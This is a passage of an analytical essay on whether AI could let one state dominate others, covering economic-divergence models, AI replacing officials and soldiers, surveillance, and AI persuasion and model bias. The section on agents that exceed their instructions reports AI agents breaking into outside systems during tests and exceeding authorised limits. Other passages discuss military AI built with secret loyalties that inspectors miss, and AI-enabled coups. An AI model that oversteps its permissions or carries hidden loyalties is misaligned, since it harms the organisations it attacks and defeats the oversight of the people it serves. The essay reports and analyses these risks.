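In these cases people fought hardest over worship, marriage and the upbringing of children, and over rules that ranked them below foreigners. They objected much less to foreign methods in trade, engineering and administration. In *The Nation and Its Fragments* (1993), the political theorist Partha Chatterjee argues that Indian nationalists were willing to learn from the West in government, economics and science, but denied that the coloniser had any authority over religion and family life, even when they wanted to reform these themselves.

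Foreign rulers have sometimes changed religious practice without provoking a revolt. Britain's 1829 ban on burning widows in India held, partly because few families followed the custom and Indians such as Rammohun Roy had campaigned against it. Defenders of the custom appealed to the Privy Council in London, lost in 1832 and did not rebel. Millions of Africans also became Christians under colonial rule, mostly without compulsion. People seem to resist a change to sacred practice most when an outsider forces it on them and no respected local group wants it.

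Elections and free speech usually threaten rulers more than the public. Indians and Egyptians demanded more self-government than Britain would allow, and many Iranians marched for it against a monarch America supported. Rulers who would lose an election therefore have good reason to present foreign demands for one as an attack on the nation or its faith.

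## How large a lead AI could give one state

Rome destroyed Jerusalem and Britain put down the Indian revolt of 1857, but neither could afford such a campaign against every people that resisted it. A state that produced more than all others combined could pay for far more soldiers and aid, and back up far more threats. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether AI could raise one country's share far above half without a war. He calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions lightly.

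### Growth that speeds up with size

Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If America's economy is eight times Britain's and both grow by 2 per cent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks this would change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work through robots. Today a country can spend extra output on machines, but it cannot quickly turn that output into more workers. With AGI it could build chips and robots to do more work, then use what they produced to build still more of them, so its economy would grow faster as it got larger.

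Davidson illustrates this with an equation:

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output, and Y(t) is its output after t years. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so k measures how strongly size speeds up growth.

Suppose two economies start with outputs of 1 and 0.5, and k is 0.01. The first initially grows at 1 per cent a year and the second at 0.5 per cent. After 80 years the first has reached 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5, and the second 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. The lead has grown from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1, and after 95 years it is 21 to 1. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 100, so the formula must stop holding before then, as energy, land or materials run short. How far ahead the leader gets depends on when that happens.

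A lead can also be measured in time. At 3 per cent growth, an economy that is 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both later follow the same path to a point where output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as its rival. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, and Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

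### Britain's rise as a guide

Davidson uses Britain as a historical anchor. Its share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent of world output. He multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, because multiplying America's 25 per cent share by eight would give an impossible 200 per cent. The ratio is now about 1 to 3, so it would become 8 to 3, giving the United States 8/11 of the total. The same method gives China about two-thirds.

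Davidson's arithmetic is correct, but he attributes the eightfold rise to the industrial revolution even though his count starts more than two centuries before it. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share of world output rose from about 3 per cent in 1700 to 9 per cent in 1870, so the ratio of its output to everyone else's roughly tripled. A similar rise would give the United States only just over half of world output, though Britain became the leading power of its day with less than a tenth.

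### Trade, suppliers and precedent

The first objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade with one another can grow as a single large economy. If the United States starts at 0.25 and the rest of the world forms a bloc of 0.75, the equation with k at 0.01 gives 0.31 and 1.88 after 80 years, so America's share falls from 25 to 14 per cent. Davidson therefore accepts that a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Above that level it could stop trading and still pull ahead, and threatening to do so would help it demand favourable terms.

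A group of allies might pass the threshold sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half of world output, but they would lose that majority if any one of them stayed out. These figures use market exchange rates. After adjusting for differences in prices, America's share is closer to 15 per cent and the group's is well below half.

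No country makes everything it needs, so an American government that broke with its foreign suppliers would have to rediscover what ASML knows about building chip-making machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave each country's share of world output unchanged. If output then doubled every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss, and it could avoid a sudden fall by separating gradually. But the leader could lose more than its rivals if the makers of the best chips and chip-making machines were in the other bloc. Davidson has since added that such suppliers could demand a large part of the profits, because they could wait a few months and deal with the country in second place instead.

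The last objection Davidson considers is about precedent. In a group of 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. But 26 of those 51 could later do the same to their partners, so people who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson suggests that some would take the risk anyway, or that AI might help them make binding promises. He gives more weight to two other replies, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop half of its own economy from breaking away. The second reply works only for a single country, and none yet produces half of the world's output.

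Davidson also considers resources that nobody owns, above all sunlight. Less than a billionth of the sun's light reaches the earth. A country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system's energy might make the lead last. But if every country claimed energy in proportion to its economic output, their relative positions would not change.

Even a state with an enormous economy might not be able to dominate rivals with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this.

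### Copying the leader

Davidson takes technology diffusion more seriously than the other objections. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States for decades.

Britain tried to prevent such copying. It barred skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and helped build working spinning machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory. Belgian, French and German manufacturers also hired British mechanics or smuggled in machines.

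AI may be even harder to keep secret. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model's answers improved when the model used more computation to produce them. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, a few months later. Customers who pay to use a model can also train their own systems on its answers.

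The leading state's companies would have strong reasons to spread its technology. American AI would be worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are abroad. Davidson imagines American systems telling German workers how to make new robots in German factories. The robots would then be in Germany, where engineers could study them and the government could tax the profits.

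Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. The country's companies would lose sales, and in America the effort would offend many people's belief in free trade with other democracies. He thinks the most likely scenario is that America and its allies would try to stop diffusion to authoritarian states by extending their export controls on chips. A small group that had seized power might also try to stop diffusion. He is more uncertain about diffusion than about any other part of the argument.

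Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thinks copying the leader's technology could be too slow to matter. If AI did research a hundred times faster than people do, the leader's newest robot could be obsolete by the time a German engineer had spent months taking it apart and working out how to make one. Spies would also learn less, because few humans would know the important secrets.

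Davidson answers that Germany will also have AI, so copying will speed up as well. Kokotajlo replies that AI six months behind the leader's could be far weaker during a rapid burst of progress. Davidson agrees this is plausible, but he expects improvements in AI software to slow eventually. Followers could then catch up in AI while the leader was still building its factories.

They disagree mainly about how fast those factories could multiply. The world's productive buildings and equipment are worth about $400 trillion. Davidson calculates that a company starting with $1 trillion worth would have to double its stock every month to pass that total within nine months. He originally expected doubling to take about a year soon after AGI, but he now thinks faster rates are more plausible.

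In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a lead of three years, or even a few months, might be decisive if progress were fast enough. He later realised that fast progress also shortens leads. If everyone makes discoveries ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secrets to stay a year ahead. If most discoveries are public, everyone advances together and the leader's margin in months shrinks. His argument now depends on the leader producing much of the world's progress itself and keeping it secret.

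### Invention and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that inventing a technology first decides which country rises. In ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast about his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he gives more weight to how widely a country adopts a general-purpose technology, one that nearly every industry can use. He criticises the common view that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry, as Britain did with cotton. He claims to explain only how technology contributed to Britain's rise, not the whole of it.

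Ding's main British example is iron. In the 1780s Henry Cort developed puddling, a process that made wrought iron cheap. Iron goods were never a large share of British exports and brought no great monopoly profits. Ding explains in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022) that the main benefit came after about 1815, when iron machinery spread through many industries. He attributes this to Britain's large supply of practically trained mechanics. Cheap coal cannot be the whole explanation, because the Netherlands also had it by then.

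The United States later overtook Britain in a similar way. Between 1870 and 1914 Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science and built sophisticated machine tools, but American manufacturers used such tools in more industries. New American public universities trained mechanical engineers and worked closely with factories. German universities produced many engineers too, but taught them more theory and had weaker links with industry.

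New technologies take time to adopt. Factories needed about four decades to get the full benefit of electricity, partly because they had to rearrange their machines around it. Ding dates the present form of AI to 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. He does not expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it fastest.

Ding's theory rests on a few industrial revolutions in which people had to redesign workplaces. AI that could do much of the redesign itself might spread faster, although a hospital would still have to change its rules and retrain its staff. His cases also allow for a large lead. The country best at using AI might pull ahead for decades, as the United States did after 1870, even if another country built the best models.

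### Whether a lead grows or shrinks

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled when an early lead would last. The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a follower in AI quality, how widely they use AI and how much hardware they have. These gaps can widen one another. Better AI encourages wider use, experience from that use improves the AI, and extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and other forces narrow the gaps.

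Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times for 20 simulated years each, drawing most settings at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial advantage lasted between three months and two years. The blocs tended to converge in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how fast investment responded.

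These percentages are not forecasts. One setting determines whether a lead in AI quality shrinks through copying or reinforces itself, as it might if better AI sped up AI research. Sytsma drew this setting's value uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5. The lead reinforces itself at any value above zero, which was the case in about five of every eight runs, and those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. A different range would have given very different results. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, and it leaves out third countries and alliances.

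Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware once the leader's income is five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases where the lead in AI quality was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12 per cent of cases where it was. Weaker measures could work better than strong ones if the follower took them earlier.

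In a shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma warns against judging the AI race by models alone. A country can match the leader's best model and still fall behind in using it or in building data centres.

### The gaps between countries

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, examines whether AI could make rich and poor countries diverge again, as the industrial revolution did. According to CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*, the paper ranks the United States first in advanced models and computing capacity, China second and the European Union behind them on most measures. AI use is more evenly spread, and middle-income countries account for much of it.

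The research group Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. In October 2025 it put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months. Both figures come from benchmark tests, so they measure how well models do on set problems and are weak evidence of how useful companies find the models.

America's lead in computing power is larger. In a data set that Epoch AI published in 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. But the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and owners may hide some of the rest, particularly in China.

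China does better on other measures. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that China produced more than 35 per cent of the research in leading journals in 2022, a larger share than the United States or the European Union. China also received nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI patents in 2024–25, though the number of patents does not measure their value.

None of these gaps is close to a hundredfold difference in income. Whether they could grow that large depends heavily on whether AI speeds up AI research, and much of the evidence on this comes from AI developers. Google said in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent. In a survey Anthropic published that December, its staff estimated that its Claude models had made them about 50 per cent more productive.

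People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial is better evidence that self-reported gains can be wrong than of what AI can do in late 2026.

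Faster programming may not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. A steadily growing lag between the leader and its rivals would be better evidence of a self-reinforcing lead. Epoch AI's estimates of China's lag ranged from 4 to 14 months between 2023 and 2025 and showed no clear upward trend.

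## Whether AI could replace local officials and soldiers

Rome and Britain relied on local people to collect taxes, judge cases, supply information and fight, and more money alone would not have freed them from bargaining with those people. If AI systems did this work, a dominant state would have less reason to leave local law and customs alone in return for cooperation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about a state and its own citizens. It argues that governments provide schools and political rights largely because they need skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its secret police, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the regime. If AI replaced these people, governments would face much less pressure to treat their citizens well.

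Dictators depend on a coalition of supporters who run the state and could abandon them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect that coalition to shrink if automated armies and bureaucracies are totally loyal to a ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that a head of state could make military AI loyal to himself instead of to the law, or that a developer could build in a secret loyalty that inspectors miss. A very small ruling group could then impose its values without compromising with generals or civil servants. Those values might be one leader's, and quite different from his country's law and politics.

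These are arguments about the future. How much AI can already do varies greatly from one task to another.

### Watching a population

The best evidence is on surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China. It matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with records of nearly three million government contracts. The combined data showed how much unrest each prefecture (the level below a province) had in each quarter, and how much facial recognition its police and other security agencies bought.

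The agencies bought more after unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, they signed 0.2 standard deviations more contracts in the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because police bought it where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They predicted how much unrest the weather would cause from 18 measures such as thunder, rain and wind, then checked whether the weather had less effect where security agencies already had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology reduced the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter. When they measured AI and high-resolution cameras together, the same increase reduced it by half. Cameras alone did not effectively reduce unrest. Nor did AI bought by hospitals,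 schools and banks, so the result is probably not just due to some places being richer or better run.

The estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and two of its four versions are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so other changes in policing could explain part of the effect. A count of reported protests also cannot show whether people had become less angry or only more careful. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

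Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. The technology apparently replaced some patrol officers, but departments still needed people to interpret its results.

### What the capital cannot see

A camera can record who came to a protest but not which village elder could have prevented it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that the people who have it cannot pass it all on to a central planner. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that states simplify what they govern so that officials can count it, and sometimes ruin it by doing so. For example, German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woods with rows of spruce.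 The first trees grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the plants and animals that kept the soil fertile.

AI weakens this objection for anything that people write down or do near a sensor. A ministry could have a model read every letter it receives, which no minister could do. But AI helps much less with knowledge that people never record or deliberately hide. For example, a farmer who hides part of his harvest from a foreign tax collector will also hide it from a chatbot if he expects the collector to use what he says.

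### Deciding cases

Governments mostly use AI to help officials. American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory issued in April 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026). The federal tax agency uses AI agents to process requests, but Salesforce, which supplies them, says the agents will not pay out money or make final decisions. The OECD (2025) examined 200 uses of AI in government and reported that many initiatives were still pilots.

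The OECD's full report, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, cites an Alan Turing Institute estimate that AI could automate 84 per cent of repetitive transactions in British public services and save 1,200 person-years of work annually. Britain has about half a million civil servants, so the saving is roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of their work. The saving is so small because the institute assumed AI would save only about a minute per transaction.

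Two governments have set targets for using AI in official work, though the targets are not yet evidence that AI can do it. The Dutch government wants to use AI to help cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15 per cent of the total, and save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). The police and the armed forces are exempt, and experts warn that many other tasks are hard to automate. The United Arab Emirates aims to move half of its federal services and operations to AI within two years, as McMullen reports in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*.

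Governments have already made serious mistakes with simpler automated systems. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of an automated risk score, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year, although many had earned it in a few months. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A modern language model might have avoided this error by asking for payslips, but officials kept Robodebt going for years despite complaints, and it took legal challenges and public pressure to end it. People under foreign rule might have no court that could stop such a scheme.

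Local elites could also learn to manipulate an automated judge. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that the written procedures governments adopt to make AI decisions easy to check also make it easier for later insiders to learn what will pass. The paper is about changes of government, but a landowner under foreign rule would have the same opportunity. Once he knew what evidence the system accepted for a land claim, he could produce it, much as people in Roman Arabia put Roman clauses into their contracts hoping to please a Roman judge.

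### Monitoring officials

A ruler could also keep human officials and use machines to check their work. Local officials in China could falsify air-pollution readings until the government automated the monitors. Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) found that reported levels of one kind of particle rose by 35 per cent immediately after the change, which suggests that the central government had been receiving false figures. Some officials then looked for ways around the machines. In Xi'an, a court convicted officials who had stuffed cotton into the monitors.

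Better information changes little unless someone acts on it. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster (2008) evaluated a scheme in which nurses used time-stamping machines to prove they had come to work. Attendance rose sharply at first, because nurses who stayed away lost pay. Local health officials then began to excuse more and more absences, and after 16 months the effect had disappeared. The machines still worked, but the scheme depended on local officials who did not want to punish the nurses. A foreign ruler could let AI impose the penalties, but would face a shortage of nurses if they resigned.

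### Using force

Soldiers who refuse to fight have ended governments, and a robot army would remove the risk of troops refusing out of sympathy for the crowd. In February 1946 up to 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British commanders could no longer count on Indian troops to put down a nationalist revolt. In February 1979 the commanders of Iran's army declared it neutral, and the last government the Shah had appointed fell the same day.

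Machines already do some of the fighting. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. The attack still needed soldiers to operate the machines remotely, but it exposed fewer of them to danger. Controlling a town is harder than capturing a trench, because the police must decide which of thousands of residents are dangerous, and they usually rely on what neighbours tell them.

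A ruler with an automated army would also depend on new groups of people, including the engineers who maintain it and perhaps foreign companies that supply its chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a successful cyberattack could disable such an army or give an enemy control of it.

### Doing without subjects' labour

Striking oil workers helped bring down the Shah of Iran because his government needed the oil revenue. If machines ran the oil fields, a strike would have little effect. Kulveit and colleagues compare states in this future to rentier states, whose governments get their money from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their people's work and can therefore give those people less attention.

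*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose monarchies spend heavily on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. A ruler who does not need people's work may still pay them to prevent unrest. The effect of oil on democracy is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) studied countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the effect appears after the 1970s, when governments took over the profits of foreign oil companies.

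Settler colonies are probably a closer precedent for foreign rule. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in 2006 that settlers mainly wanted land, whereas other colonisers wanted people to work it. Britain needed Indian peasants to farm and pay taxes, and it let them keep their family law. It had little use for Aboriginal people's labour in much of Australia, and took their land without recognising their laws.

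The cattle stations of northern Australia did need Aboriginal workers. In August 1966 about 200 Gurindji stockmen and their families walked off the Wave Hill station over pay and conditions, and they soon also demanded their land back. In 1975 the government returned part of it. Supporters in the cities helped, but the workers would have had less leverage if the station had never needed them.

A state that did not need foreign workers might also have less reason to spread its own values. It could leave most people's language and schooling alone and take the minerals it wanted.

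### Agents that exceed their instructions

AI officials would be loyal only if they did what their rulers intended, which AI agents do not always do. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a model that did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

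These agents were more like the overzealous officers who enlarged the British Empire without permission than like a corrupt governor who takes bribes for himself. Charles Napier conquered Sindh, now in Pakistan, in 1843, and the governor-general annexed it. The East India Company's directors in London condemned the annexation but kept the territory. Faster communication later made such unauthorized expansion rarer. AI agents can act much faster than people can supervise them, so the problem could return even with instant communication.

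An official may also behave because he fears dismissal or prison. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) explains that accountability depends on a person responding to reward and punishment. With AI, a ruler would have to rely on training and testing instead. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that this lack of accountability endangers democracies as well as dictatorships, because both are building AI into basic functions of the state. Fewer than a third of American federal agencies have a documented procedure for shutting down their AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*.

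Unlike human officials, AI agents have no relatives to enrich, and engineers can test and retrain them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a loyal model and fill every post with copies of it. But if that model had a hidden flaw, the copies in every province would share it and could all rebel at once, a risk Rome rarely faced with its governors. Rulers could keep people to check the AI agents, but they would then still need those people's loyalty. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it.

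### Ruling foreign peoples

The Chinese study concerns a government that already had police stations, identity records and officials who spoke the language. A foreign power would have to set these up itself or get them from the local government.

Xinjiang, in western China, is a partial test, because its Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities differ from China's Han majority in language and religion. The government built an intensive surveillance system there and detained, by common estimates, about a million people. It also advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year to July 2017, according to Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, and many of the applicants for the lowest-ranking police posts came from the minorities themselves. Even with surveillance technology, the government still used local people to police their neighbours. The main results of Beraja and colleagues are of little use for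 studying Xinjiang, because they leave out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of the region's security AI contracts.

In Afghanistan, American forces collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from many people. The data helped them identify some bomb-makers, but it could not make Afghan soldiers fight for the US-backed government, which collapsed in August 2021. The Taliban captured some of the scanners.

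Most foreign governments would also control the cameras, telephone networks and tax records that an AI administrator needed. They could refuse access or supply false data, and the dominant state would then have to bargain with or conquer them. Even if AI made conquest safe, the dominant state could disarm a country without governing it. Amadori and colleagues quote one supporter of the dominance doctrine, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagines a victorious United States promising not to interfere in its rivals' affairs if they accept limits on AI. Under that arrangement, the rivals would keep their own courts and political parties.

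Surveillance technology is more likely to reach foreign peoples through their own rulers. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found that firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a security contract that followed unrest. A president who buys such a system may depend on the supplier for repairs, but he can also watch his opponents more closely, which makes him harder to overthrow. A foreign power that wants him to change his laws might then be unable to pressure him by threatening to back his opponents.

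Subjects can use AI too. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of Estonia's government, says in ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State* that citizens with AI agents may have better technology than the governments that serve them. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, had sent one request for official records in seven years, then sent five in two weeks. A million people could likewise use AI to appeal against their tax bills. A foreign ruler could answer the appeals with AI, or ignore them and lose one of the few ways of learning what subjects will not accept.

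## Whether AI could change what people believe

Ruling people who object is expensive even if machines do the policing, so a dominant state would gain a lot from subjects who agreed with it. Earlier powers sought this agreement mostly among elites. Rome courted town councillors, Macaulay wanted a small class of interpreters, and American officials dealt mainly with ministers and professionals, although Hollywood reached many more people. An AI assistant can talk to a farmer as easily as to a minister, every day and in the farmer's own language. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI assistants each week. They could spread a state's values only if their answers reflected those values and changed what users thought.

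### Whether models reflect their makers' outlook

In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues put survey questions about values to five of OpenAI's GPT models and compared the answers with national surveys. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), all five models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and far from those of many poorer ones. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that asking the models to answer as people from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's values for over 70 per cent of countries. But *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that the Western pattern held whatever culture the prompt named, so such instructions probably moved the answers only part of the way.

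All five models came from one American company, and much of their training text was in English. Either fact could explain the result. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from eight countries. They asked the models to describe 3,991 political figures in the official languages of the United Nations, without saying they wanted opinions. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person on a five-point scale.

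The models differed most on a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in their average ratings on 61 political themes. Two models built for Arabic speakers were at the conservative extreme. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. A model's ratings also changed with the language of the question, and American models differed from one another on progressive values. Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of these differences may come from how the models judge tone.

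Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training) and then train it to behave as an assistant (post-training). Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested which stage creates national bias. They compared seven small open-weight models from American, French and Chinese developers before and after post-training. They gave each model descriptions of disputes between two countries, such as one over a military aircraft shot down after crossing a border, and asked which country had acted more justifiably.

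Six of the seven models were close to neutral before post-training. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 ended up clearly pro-China, going from roughly even odds of favouring China to about 18 to 1. Six moves out of seven in the expected direction could still be chance, though a test that takes the size of each move into account suggests this is less likely. If larger models behave in the same way, a developer can give a model a national outlook late in training, whatever text it learned from. A foreign government that adapts an open-weight model could replace that outlook with its own.

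Leading models show national leanings on some tests and not on others. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) had models score identical policies and varied only the country that endorsed them. Google's Gemini gave the policies an average score of 85 when the United States endorsed them and 50 when China did. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave 72 and about 55, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern. China's DeepSeek gave about 85 in both cases.

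*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had models vote on resolutions the United Nations had adopted, without telling them how any country had voted. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the United States voted least like GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. DeepSeek's votes were closest to France's. GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of the resolutions, which may only mean that models tend to approve of humanitarian language.

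The two results are compatible. American models may have absorbed the ideals that the United States promoted after 1945 but not its reasons for voting against particular resolutions. A government that wanted a model to defend its current policies would have to demand it, and some governments already make such demands. China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models free of what he considered ideological bias, such as support for diversity programmes.

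Other researchers doubt that a model's nationality matters much. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which 96.3 per cent of models scored as left-libertarian on a political quiz. But *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared two American and two Chinese models in their home languages and found that each pair broadly matched its country's values, although DeepSeek departed from China's in places.

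The language of the question still affects newer models, but not in a consistent direction. Bladon and Bent found that France's Mistral favoured France only when they asked in French, though in English it mostly gave neither of the two permitted answers. Switching from English to Chinese moved five of the seven models towards China, but the shift was not clearly larger than in the same models before post-training. A dominant state could not assume that an assistant that expressed the state's values in English would express them equally in Hindi.

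### How well models persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked to a model told only to be persuasive moved 8.3 points further towards its position, on a 100-point scale, than a control group did. Those whose model was told to offer facts and evidence moved 10.6 points further than the control group.

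Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a system to pick the most persuasive of several replies. With its help, a small open-weight model did at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A state that led in AI would therefore not have a monopoly on persuasion, because its opponents could train cheap models to counter its arguments.

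Almost 30 per cent of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, compared with 16 per cent on average.

The next experiments compared AI with unusually persuasive people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose ten British policy issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points by text, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

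AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to replies of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it. All the conversations were in writing, so AI might have less of an advantage in a village meeting.

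AI also led people to give more to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, while those who had talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the opinion studies, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

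AI may change some beliefs for months. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later.

Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in Canada and Poland, and the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. Both countries are democracies where voters often hear from rival parties, so the result may not apply to people who have grown up under censorship.

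### When people know the source is foreign

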